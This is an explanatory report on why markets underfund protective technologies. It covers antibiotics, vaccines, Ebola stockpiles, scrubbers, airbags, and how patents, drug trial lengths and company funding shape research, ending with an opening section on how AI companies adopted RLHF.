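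It is too early to tell whether the payments produce new antibiotics, since plazomicin, for example, took nine years from its first human trial to approval. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) calls the subscription model world-leading but reports very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. UKHSA's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* reports 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in 2025, 16.8% more than in 2019, although growth slowed to 3.2% in the final year. These numbers are weak evidence of whether the subscription works, because it covers two existing drugs and is meant to change what companies start working on. Wells and colleagues think such schemes have improved patients' access to the drugs they cover, which is a smaller achievement but can be observed sooner.

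Other governments are following. DZIF's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) describes two measures the European Union adopted on 25 November 2026. Member states may join a subscription scheme, and a company that develops a priority antibiotic can earn a voucher that delays competition for a different medicine. The voucher costs governments nothing upfront, but patients and insurers pay for it through higher prices for the other medicine.

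Some private money still goes into infectious disease. In December 2026, pharmaphorum's *UK's F2G to be bought by Shionogi for up to $1.55bn* (2026) reported that the Japanese drug company Shionogi had offered $800 million upfront for a start-up with an experimental treatment for fungal infections.

### Vaccines

A vaccine's customers are healthy when they buy it, and this alone can make it less profitable than a cure. Kremer and Snyder (2015), in *Preventives versus Treatments*, explain why with an example. A disease does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. Ninety people have a 10% chance of catching it, and ten are certain to. A company with a cure can wait until 19 people are ill and charge each of them $100, earning $1,900. A company with a vaccine has to set a price before anyone falls ill, and it earns $1,000 whether it charges $100 and sells only to the ten people at high risk or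 charges $10 and sells to everyone.

Both products prevent the same $1,900 of harm, but the vaccine's maker keeps only 53% of the value. If each product costs slightly more to develop than it would earn, neither gets made, although society would gain almost $900 from the vaccine.

The gap in revenue depends on how unevenly risk is spread. Kremer and Snyder used American survey data on numbers of sexual partners to calculate that an HIV vaccine would earn 26% as much as an equally effective treatment. The corresponding figures were 43% for heart attacks and 55% for human papillomavirus (HPV), which is much more common than HIV. Allowing for differences in income raises the figures to about 38% for HIV, 62% for heart attacks and 80% for HPV.

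Commercial incentives can also favour vaccines over drugs. Before catching polio, people cannot know whether they will be among the few it paralyses, so they may all value a vaccine about equally. After infection, their need for treatment differs greatly. Polio has had a vaccine for decades and still has no good drug treatment, though scientific obstacles may have mattered more than profits.

These calculations assume perfect products, a single seller and customers who spend their own money. In practice, governments and insurers buy many vaccines, which reduces the bias. Some bias remains if these buyers negotiate the price after the company has spent its research money. The AI provider in Tsoy's model has the same problem.

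Kremer and Snyder also found that diseases whose risk is concentrated in particular groups or regions were up to 40 percentage points less likely to have a vaccine, but no less likely to have a drug. That fits the theory, but it could also be because these diseases happen to be harder to vaccinate against. Their earlier paper, *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?*, adds that a vaccine reduces its own future sales by stopping the disease from spreading.

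### Ebola before and after the outbreaks

Almost everyone at risk of Ebola had little money, and between outbreaks hardly anyone was at risk. The first work on a vaccine had little to do with patients in Africa. *Why existing vaccines won't help this Ebola outbreak* (Landman, 2026) traces it to the 1990s and fears that the former Soviet Union wanted to turn the virus into a weapon.

Canadian government scientists developed an Ebola vaccine that made headlines in 2005 by protecting monkeys. Maclean's reports that in 2010 Canada sold the licence for $205,000 to a subsidiary of the small American company NewLink Genetics, hoping to get the vaccine into human trials. Little happened. By 2014 Heinz Feldmann, who had led the research, had long since given up hope that anyone would make the vaccine, according to IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer.

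The West African epidemic of 2014 changed this within months. Merck bought the rights in a deal that earned NewLink $50 million, according to PBS, and trials in Guinea went ahead because Canada donated 800 vials from its own stock. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved the vaccine, now called Ervebo, at the end of 2019. The lack of a market explains only part of the delay, since Canada could have paid for early trials itself instead of relying on a company that had neither the money nor the factories to run them.

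Today, Ebola vaccines are bought mainly for a stockpile in Switzerland. Gavi, an international organisation that buys vaccines for poorer countries, explains in *What is the Ebola vaccine stockpile?* that outbreaks are too rare and sporadic to create a commercial market, so manufacturers would have little reason to keep making the vaccines without a stockpile.

The stockpile protects against the Zaire species of the virus. Before 2026, the related Bundibugyo species had caused only two known outbreaks, of 56 and 57 cases (Gounder, *Congo's New Ebola Outbreak Has No Vaccine, No Treatment*). Researchers had tested a Bundibugyo vaccine in monkeys, but it had gone unused since 2011 (*The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf*). In May 2026, the authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a Bundibugyo outbreak. By 30 November, it had caused more than 12,100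 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). That day, doctors in the city of Bunia gave the first doses of a different vaccine, from Oxford University and the Serum Institute of India, in a trial to test whether it prevents the disease.

The decision to leave the older vaccine unfinished looked more reasonable in 2012, when there were 113 recorded cases, than it does now. Suppose $100 million would have paid for a finished vaccine and a stockpile, preventing 3,000 deaths in the present outbreak. If preventing a death is worth $100,000, the spending made sense only if such an outbreak was more than 33% likely. At $1 million per death, the threshold falls to 3.3%. No company could have collected either amount for preventing a death, so we can't infer from companies' lack of interest whether the vaccine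 was worth funding.

Public and charitable money is again supplying the demand. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, has committed up to $58.5 million to another Bundibugyo vaccine, from Moderna, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). In Associated Press' *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026), Doctors Without Borders asks for prices that cover manufacturing costs plus a reasonable profit. Such prices would help patients now, but if companies expect them in every outbreak, someone else will have to fund the research because sales will not repay it.

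### Promising to buy in advance

CEPI's grants are push funding, which pays for research. Pull funding is money promised to whoever delivers a result. In an advance market commitment, a form of pull funding, donors promise before a vaccine is available to pay a set price for doses that meet a set standard. This deals with the bargaining problem that Kremer and Snyder describe, because donors settle the price before the company invests.

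The largest early example was a scheme for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in countries that could not afford the vaccine sold in rich ones. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme began in 2009. Manufacturers agreed to sell at no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and donors topped up the price of the early doses to $7. Each company earned a share of the $1.5 billion based on how much it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, earned 15% of the money, or $225 million.

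GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer joined the programme in 2010. Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that it had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Critics replied that the donors had rewarded work already done. European regulators had approved GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine a few months before the donors signed the final agreement, and Pfizer's was close to approval. Both companies had developed their vaccines for rich countries and would have finished them anyway. The critics were right that the commitment didn't lead to the vaccines' invention, and the lives saved don't change that. But the commitment may still have persuaded the companies to build more factory capacity. Kremer and his co-authors note that pneumococcal vaccine spread through poor countries faster than rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, although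 the two also differed in other ways. The Serum Institute of India introduced a third pneumococcal vaccine about ten years later, at around $2 a dose, but its developers had charitable research grants as well as the prospect of sales.

If a terrorist releases anthrax, everyone in the area benefits from a stock of vaccine, but hardly anyone would buy a dose beforehand. So in 2004 the United States Congress created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack.

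BioShield's first large contract failed. The government promised a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with payment on delivery. VaxGen ran into technical trouble, missed a deadline for starting a trial, and lost the contract in 2006 without delivering anything. A guaranteed buyer is of limited use to a company that can't pay its staff until the product is ready. That same year, Congress set up an agency, BARDA, to fund development, and allowed partial payments before delivery. BioShield later bought smallpox vaccine and treatments for anthrax.

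BioShield has since expanded to antibiotics. In April 2026 BARDA gave Shionogi a contract worth an initial $119 million and up to $482 million in total for cefiderocol, one of the two drugs in the British pilot. The contract pays for doses, an American factory and further trials. BARDA's first purchase, which Shionogi puts at $36.9 million, was about 46 times what Achaogen earned from plazomicin in 2018. BARDA had also given $96 million for the final stage of plazomicin's trials, but nobody promised to buy the drug afterwards.

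### Sulphur dioxide scrubbers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes most of the gas from a power station's smoke, usually by spraying it with a slurry of limestone. The benefit goes to people downwind, sometimes in another country. The power company pays for the equipment and has slightly less electricity to sell, because the scrubber uses some.

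Battersea power station in London used scrubbers to remove sulphur from its smoke from the 1930s, after people objected to having such a large station in the city. Elsewhere there was little demand, and inventors took out few patents until about 1970, when the United States passed the Clean Air Act. The first federal limits let new power stations comply by burning low-sulphur coal. A stricter rule in 1979 required them to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing scrubbers. Coal-mining interests in the eastern states, where the coal is high in sulphur, had lobbied for this rule, so its purpose was not purely environmental.

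*Effect of Government Actions on Technological Innovation for SO2 Control* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2003) examined a century of patents, along with costs, conference papers and interviews with experts. It concluded that regulation stimulated invention more than government research money alone did, and that inventors responded even to the expectation of regulation. The government had funded research on sulphur before 1970, but this had not stimulated a comparable amount of invention. The rules also influenced which technologies inventors worked on. Once the 1979 rule made scrubbers unavoidable, inventors lost interest in cleaning coal before burning it. The capital cost of a standard scrubber fell by about half over the following two decades, partly because operators learned from running scrubbers.

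In 1990 Congress capped total emissions at about half their 1980 level and let power companies trade permits to emit. Economists expected this to encourage innovation, but the number of new scrubber patents had already peaked. Many plants found it cheaper to switch to low-sulphur coal than to install a scrubber, so the more flexible rule shrank the market for scrubbers. Taylor and her colleagues argued in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005) that the history does not show that trading encourages invention better than older kinds of rules do.

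Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used records from individual power stations to study what the patents achieved. Before 1990, new inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make them remove more sulphur. After 1990, new inventions did improve removal, because permit trading rewarded it. If the law requires 90% removal at a plant that would emit 50,000 tons a year without a scrubber, the owner earns nothing extra from a scrubber that removes 95%. Under trading, removing the additional 2,500 tons frees up permits that the owner can sell for $375,000 a year at $150 a ton. Someone who only counted patents would conclude that the 1990 law did nothing for innovation, but it led to scrubbers that removed more sulphur, which was what mattered to people downwind.

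### Airbags

An airbag mainly protects the people in the car, so the buyer had a reason to pay for it, and the usual argument about externalities is weaker here. Yet car makers used to say that safety does not sell. They often cited Ford's 1956 campaign for seat belts and padded dashboards, during which Chevrolet outsold Ford. The whole car market also shrank that year, though, and one campaign is weak evidence.

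John Hetrick, an American engineer, patented an airbag in 1953, but no car maker adopted it before the patent expired. The federal government proposed requiring some form of automatic protection in 1969, and General Motors offered airbags on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976. The company had prepared to sell 100,000 a year but sold about 10,000 in three years. Supporters of airbags objected that it had offered them on few models and that dealers had discouraged buyers. The sales were also a poor test of demand because hardly anyone had seen an airbag work.

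The dispute over a mandate lasted two decades. One transport secretary suspended the requirement in 1976, the next restored it in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries and so had a financial interest in preventing them, sued the government. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary, and remarked that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". A new rule in 1984 phased in automatic protection but allowed self-fastening seat belts instead of airbags. In 1991 Congress finally required airbags specifically, in all new cars from the autumn of 1997.

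The government ordered 5,000 Fords with driver airbags in the mid-1980s to create some demand. Chrysler, whose chairman Lee Iacocca had been a prominent opponent of airbags, made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them heavily. Most new cars had one well before the deadline, and prices fell as suppliers began making them by the million. Mannering and Winston, in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (1995), concluded that buyers had become willing to pay for airbags as they learned what airbags did, and doubted that the mandate was needed. The effects of learning and regulation are hard to separate, since drivers learned from cars that manufacturers had equipped partly because of the 1984 rule.

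The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that front airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. They also killed more than 290 people, many of them children. The federal test required cars to protect an adult who was not wearing a seat belt, so manufacturers built airbags that inflated forcefully. After NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997, these deaths became much rarer.

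Later safety equipment has sold more easily. In 2016, 20 car makers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new cars sold in the United States, and they had done so by the end of 2023, before any law required it. Public crash ratings helped, since buyers no longer had to rely on manufacturers' claims about safety. But for decades the American government's star ratings covered only the protection of people inside the car. Between 2009 and 2022, pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by about 80%. Researchers disagree about how much of this rise is due to larger vehicles, and phones and road design probably contributed. Still, the old saying that safety doesn't sell seems to be wrong about protection that buyers get for themselves and can check, though it seems closer to the truth about protection for the people they might hit.

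### Where the demand came from

Airbags are the only one of the four technologies for which ordinary customers took over much of the demand, and the only one that mainly protects the buyer. The law made polluters buy scrubbers. Governments and donors became the customers for reserve antibiotics and Ebola vaccines, and there is no sign that private buyers would replace them if they stopped.

Whoever created the demand also had to specify what they wanted, and companies delivered that fairly exactly. The 1979 rule led to cheaper scrubbers that removed no more sulphur than before. The Ebola stockpile paid for protection against one species of the virus but not the other. The pneumococcal commitment rewarded companies for supplying vaccine, and they supplied it. Funders therefore need to know in some detail what a good countermeasure would look like, which is easier for a vaccine than for a countermeasure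 to a danger nobody has yet met.

Funding often came late. Money for Ebola came after thousands of people had fallen ill, both in 2014 and in 2026. BioShield is the main exception because it was created to prepare for a hypothetical attack, though Congress created it less than three years after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists.

All four histories are also biased evidence. In each, somebody had at least a prototype before the money arrived, which is how we know that something was missing. Countermeasures that nobody began to develop leave behind no bankrupt company or neglected vial, so we cannot estimate from these cases how common such countermeasures are.

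## Do patents steer university research away from reducing risk?

University scientists do not depend on customers, so they could do the protective research that companies leave out. But since 1980 American universities have been able to patent discoveries from government-funded research. A patent gives its owner the sole right to an invention, normally for 20 years from the application, so universities can charge companies for using their discoveries. This gives universities and their staff a reason to prefer discoveries that sell.

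Economists have found strong signs that companies neglect drugs that take a long time to test, including drugs that prevent disease, and patents are probably part of the reason. The evidence that patents change what academics study is weaker. Grants, jobs and access to computing power probably matter more than patents in AI, where the leading start-ups take out few of them.

### How a discovery becomes a licence

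Before 1980, the American government usually kept the rights to inventions from research it funded, and companies took up few of those inventions. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, other non-profits and small firms own inventions they made with government funding. A university that takes ownership has to seek a patent, share the royalties with the inventor and spend what remains on research or education.

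A scientist who finds something with commercial potential must report it to the university's technology transfer office. Staff there judge whether it could make money, decide whether to apply for a patent and look for a company to license it. The average office received 78 such reports in 2003 and filed 40 new patent applications, according to *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2006). A typical agreement gives the inventor 40% of the licence revenue. A scientist who publishes a better test for whether chemicals cause cancer, and lets everyone use it, gets no royalties.

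Many licences are exclusive, meaning only one company may use the invention. A company that has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on clinical trials usually insists on exclusivity, because otherwise a rival could sell the same drug without paying for the trials. Exclusivity makes less sense when a discovery is cheap to put into practice, because it mainly keeps others from using the discovery. The law doesn't require licences to be exclusive, and Stanford University licensed its gene-splicing patents to hundreds of companies.

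The prospect of royalties might change which questions scientists study. Or scientists might study the same questions, while patents determine which answers companies turn into products. For example, a cancer researcher may spend a career on prevention and then find that no company will pay for the trial. Someone who looked only at the researcher's papers would miss this problem.

### Drugs that take too long to test

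In the five years before 2015, American regulators approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. Most such drugs add only a little to survival. Genentech's Avastin, for instance, extended it from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. Budish, Roin and Williams asked in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) whether the length of clinical trials could explain this.

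Drug companies usually apply for a patent soon after they discover a compound, because a rival might file first or someone might reveal the idea. The patent's 20-year term starts then, but the company can't sell the drug until a trial shows that it works, which for cancer usually means that patients live longer. The healthier the patients are, the longer the trial takes. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the difference. A company funded the first, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread and took three years. The government's National Cancer Institute funded the second, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and took 18 years. If a company applied for a patent on the day each trial began, it would have 17 years of protected sales after the first trial and two after the second.

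Budish and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let T be the length of the patent and t the length of the trial, both in years. Let δ be the value today of a benefit that arrives in a year, compared with the same benefit now. It is a little below 1, because of interest and because a better drug may come along. The share of the drug's total useful life that falls under the patent is then

1 − δ^(T − t).

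With T at 20 and δ at 0.95, the share is 58% for the three-year trial and 10% for the 18-year trial. The formula already allows for society's loss when a drug arrives late, so it measures how much faster the company's reward shrinks than the drug's value to patients. If impatient managers discount each year by a further 5%, the shares drop to 36% and 4%.

American law reduces this effect a little. Some drugs get an extra half-year of patent life for each year in trials, up to a maximum of five extra years, as long as the total after approval does not exceed 14 years. The drug with the 18-year trial could then have seven years of protection instead of two, which is still much less than 17. Since 2010, some biological drugs have also been protected from copies for 12 years after approval, however long their trials took.

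To see whether companies behave this way, the three economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (has come back) | Few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (has spread to distant organs) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
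| Localised (has not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Does not apply | About 500 |

They then divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and stage. A group with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average, and the pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients.

This could mean that early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or that dying patients want new drugs more. Leukaemias and lymphomas provide a test. Regulators have long accepted blood cell counts and similar measurements as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. A quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about is called a surrogate endpoint. If long trials put companies off, blood cancers with good survival rates should not be neglected in the same way.

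Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and blood cancers with better survival rates did not have fewer trials than those with worse ones. Among the deadliest cancers, where using a surrogate endpoint in place of survival saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely that blood cancers have more trials just because they are easier to study.

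Everyone prefers quick results, so Budish and colleagues still had to show that long trials deterred companies more than they should deter society. They compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. The registry named a sponsor for only about half the trials. Among those, about 120 lasted more than 20 years. The public paid for all but six of these, and the dates for those six look like typing errors.

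The history of preventive drugs is also consistent with the idea that long trials discourage private investment. By 2015 American regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines for preventing cancer. Four relied on surrogate endpoints. The makers of the cervical cancer vaccines, for example, only had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease. Publicly funded trials supported the other two. The lower profits on preventives that Kremer and Snyder describe would also discourage companies from developing them, so the length of trials may not be the whole explanation.

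### What the delay costs

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, especially where patients already had a fair chance of surviving. Budish and colleagues estimate that if other cancers had followed the same pattern, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which they convert into 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that comes to about 890,000 years of life. Valued at $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, though the 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion.

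Patents are not to blame for all of this. Faster trials would help patients even if companies had perfect incentives, so the $89 billion is an estimate of what slow trials cost, not of how badly companies choose. The data also cannot separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatient managers. Williams (2019) says in *What inventions are we missing?*, the slides for a later talk, that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents".

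The estimate also assumes that other cancers could have surrogates as good as blood counts. Naci (2025) warns that surrogate endpoints leave substantial uncertainty about whether approved drugs benefit patients. Some doctors are unhappy with them even in blood cancers. The review *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12% of recent blood cancer trials used overall survival as their main measure, compared with 35% of trials for solid tumours, and criticises this. A drug that improves a blood count without helping anybody live longer would make trial results look better but wouldn't benefit patients. Still, survival in blood cancers rose, so at least some of the extra research was worthwhile.

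Someone also has to fund the research that identifies good surrogates. Drugs for high blood pressure and high cholesterol reached the market largely because the Framingham Heart Study, a government-funded project that followed people for decades, had shown that both conditions predict heart disease. No single company had much reason to pay for such a study, since every rival could use the results.

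Starting a drug's patent term when the drug goes on sale would remove the part of the problem that patents cause. It would not make companies less impatient or give them a reason to fund research whose results nobody can own. Budish and colleagues point out that no company would pay for an expensive trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) also mentions a concern that stronger patents can hold back later research.

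### Drugs that nobody can patent

Some drugs get no patent protection because an invention has to be new and not obvious. *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (Roin, 2009) argues that these rules make little sense for medicines, because the idea for a drug is worth little until somebody has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on trials. Makers of generic copies can rely on those trials to get their own products approved, so the company that ran them needs protection even if the idea was old or obvious.

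A university chemist who mentions a compound in a paper can make it unpatentable long before anyone tests it as a medicine. American inventors have a year after publication to apply, but they may not realise in time what they have found. Companies also make their own compounds unpatentable when they file applications that cover huge numbers of them and later drop most, because the dropped compounds are no longer new. A compound may also be too obvious to patent if existing science gives chemists good reason to expect that it will work, so some of the most promising drugs are the hardest to protect.

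According to Roin, companies check drug candidates for patent problems at least three times before human trials and often abandon those with weak protection. In his conference slides, Roin (2012) quotes a medicinal chemist's remark that "needless to say, the lead structure series must be patentable". He also lists rejected patent applications for drugs against diabetes, strokes, tuberculosis and malaria, which are visible only because the applicants appealed.

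Nobody knows how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, since most experimental drugs fail and companies drop these too early to find out. Roin's argument also applies to drugs in general, so it does not show that preventives are affected more than treatments. Critics of universities usually worry that academics patent too much, but Roin argues that some useful drugs never reach patients because academics published them without patenting them first. He proposes that the US Food and Drug Administration guarantee every new drug a long period without generic competition once it has passed its trials, whether or not it has a patent.

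### What academics choose to study

In surveys, academic scientists have said that patenting shifts research towards commercial priorities and delays publication. Publication records suggest that these effects are smaller than the surveys imply.

Azoulay and two colleagues followed 3,862 American life scientists over careers between 1968 and 1999. Only 473 (12%) patented anything. These scientists had been publishing more than the rest all along, and their work was closer to industry early in their careers, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's chance of patenting in each year from their record up to then. They gave extra weight to scientists whose patenting, or lack of it, was unlikely given that record. This makes the two groups more alike, but only in characteristics the data cover.

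The study used the words in paper titles to measure what the research was about. A paper scored as more "patentable" if its title contained words that scientists with patents used often. After a scientist's first patent application, this score rose by 8.8%. The share of papers with a co-author from a company rose by 29.4%, so a scientist who had written 10% of papers with company researchers would now write about 13% with them. The scientists also published slightly more often in journals popular with industry. They published roughly a quarter more papers, with no clear change in quality, although critics had feared they would publish less.

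Those are modest changes, and they affected a minority. If 12% of scientists shift by 8.8% and the others don't change, the average shift is about 1%. The true figure could be higher, because scientists who hoped for a patent and never got one may also have changed direction. It could also be lower, because scientists whose work had recently become more patentable were 36% to 40% more likely to apply, so some had turned towards commercial questions before they had a patent. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that patenting changes research partly because scientists who patent get to know researchers in companies and pick up new questions from them.

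Agrawal and Henderson (2002) studied 236 scientists in the mechanical engineering and electrical engineering departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over 15 years. Patenting had no effect on how much they published. Most never patented anything, and most of those interviewed thought patents carried less than 10% of the knowledge that left their laboratories. This is a small sample from an unusual university, but the research is closer to AI than life sciences research is, since MIT's computer scientists belong to the electrical engineering department.

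Lach and Schankerman (2008) compared royalty rules at about 100 American universities and found that universities that gave inventors a larger share of royalties earned more from licences, mostly because their inventions were more valuable rather than more numerous. Part of the difference arose because generous universities attract commercially minded scientists, who might have done the same research elsewhere.

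Norway provides a sharper test. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright. The government then gave universities most of the rights, much as in the United States, and left the inventor with about a third of the income. Hvide and Jones (2018) found that university researchers' rates of patenting and of founding companies both fell by about half. So academics respond strongly to money when they decide what to do with a discovery, but this doesn't tell us whether money affects which discoveries they look for. The result also means that a law like Bayh-Dole, which shares royalties between university and inventor, may encourage less commercial activity than one that lets the inventor keep everything.

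None of these studies of academics measured risk-reducing research directly. Patentability is a poor proxy for it, since vaccines and new cosmetics are both easy to patent. If patents do pull scientists away from protective work, the losses are most likely in research that produces no new product, such as finding hazards in chemicals already on sale or testing old drugs for new uses. To check, researchers would have to sort papers by whether they mainly help to prevent harm and see whether the mix changes after a scientist starts patenting. Budish and colleagues come closest because they count prevention trials, but they studied who pays for trials, not what interests academics.

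The evidence is also mostly about medicine and biology. One reason is that about half of university patents were in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, as Rai and Eisenberg reported in 2003. Computer scientists face quite different incentives.

### Why patents matter less in AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that specialise in AI models own far fewer AI patents than older technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. They don't depend on patents the way a drug company does.

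Secrecy often protects an invention better than a patent does. A patent application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish it after 18 months. A drug company has little choice but to patent, because chemists can analyse a pill, but an AI company can keep its training methods secret and sell access to the finished model over the internet. It would also struggle to enforce a patent on a training method, since it can't see what happens inside a rival's data centre. A patent's 20 years of protection are also worth little if the method is out of date after two years.

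American courts have also made software harder to patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. A federal appeals court applied this to AI in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), rejecting patents that merely used established machine learning methods on a new kind of data. But later in 2025, the US patent office accepted that a Google DeepMind method for helping a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones was the kind of invention a patent can cover. Google also has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, but its rivals use transformers anyway.

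A professor who invents a better way to read a model's internal workings will therefore usually publish it, often with the code, and has little to gain from the technology transfer office. Patents are unlikely to pull many AI researchers away from safety. Corporate impatience, however, can discourage slow research even where patents don't matter. In the model of Budish and colleagues, a company with impatient managers neglects research that takes many years to pay off, even if nobody can imitate the company and it loses nothing when a patent expires.

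Secrecy also hinders university research. Academics can't check an AI company's training method for dangers if it is unpublished, whereas they can read a drug company's patent.

### Company grants in academic AI

Company funding might steer academic AI research more than patents do. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured the share of papers at ten leading AI conferences that had company funding. It rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and charities funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and roughly 40% of the papers named no funder.

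The 9% counts papers for which the database lists a company among the funders, information taken mostly from the acknowledgements. It misses papers by a company's own staff unless the acknowledgements mention company funding, and papers whose authors forgot to mention a grant. It may also miss free computing power or early access to a model. Gnewuch and Ruas therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. The count includes authors outside universities, so it doesn't measure the share of academic papers that companies fund. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it.

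The fall after 2020 may reflect a change in where companies published rather than a loss of interest in research. They had begun to release important work on their own websites and as preprints, without submitting it to a conference. The figures also stop in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and investment began to grow rapidly, so the share today could be quite different.

As far as these data show, company-funded papers covered only slightly different topics from other papers. Papers with company funding made 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while papers with public or charitable funding leaned more towards theory. But the fields are broad, such as computer vision, and safety is not among them, so a professor could switch from making chatbots safer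 to making them more persuasive without changing these numbers.

Companies may also influence what other researchers consider important. The typical company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers, though part of the gap probably arises because companies choose researchers who are already successful. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but their method exaggerates the difference. They counted a group's highly cited papers as the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. Because h grows more slowly than the group does, a small group will have a higher percentage of highly cited papers than a large one even if the papers are equally good.

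### Jobs and computing power

A student who wants to work at an AI company has a reason to choose a topic the company cares about, whoever pays for the degree. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *Science* that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. These moves could draw people away from safety or towards it, depending on whom the companies hire. They also take experienced supervisors out of universities, which affects what the next students can learn.

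The same pressure could affect people whose job is to criticise the industry, because a university researcher who hopes for a grant or a job from a company has something to lose by publishing bad news about its product. Another study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. A tie does not prove that the company influenced the paper, and some authors may know about the risks because they worked there.

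Limited computing power restricts academics more directly. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the average AI model from industry in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic one. Few universities can afford to train a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so academics who want to know how such models behave must study models built by others.

A small budget does not necessarily push academics away from safety. It might even encourage them to look for flaws, because examining an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. What they can study depends on how much access the developer gives them. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they can do interpretability research and change the model to see what happens. If they can reach the model only through a company's website, they can ask it questions, but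 they can't look inside it or repeat its training with one safeguard removed. The company can also change the model halfway through an experiment or stop giving them access.

Company funding can also steer research towards safety. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and university laboratories could apply. Such grants pay for research that might not happen otherwise, but the company chooses which dangers they cover. A professor who wants to study whether that company is developing AI too fast will probably need other funding.

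## Which AI safety work do companies pay for, and which do they leave?

AI companies readily pay for safety work that also makes their models more useful. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly because they worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. It became a standard step in building chatbots. Companies publish much less about the harm their products may do to the public, or about what could go wrong when many AI systems interact. In 2026, safety also became a condition for selling models, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic came to doubt that their employers could safely release their strongest ones.

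### How RLHF became a product

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF for tasks whose goal is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. No simple formula defines a well-scrambled egg, and a robot trained on a crude one may score well but cook the egg badly. The paper connects this problem with worries about misalignment, where an AI system's goals differ from what people want, and points out that solving it would let people use AI for many more tasks.

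In their method, a person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every clip a score. If two clips score A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

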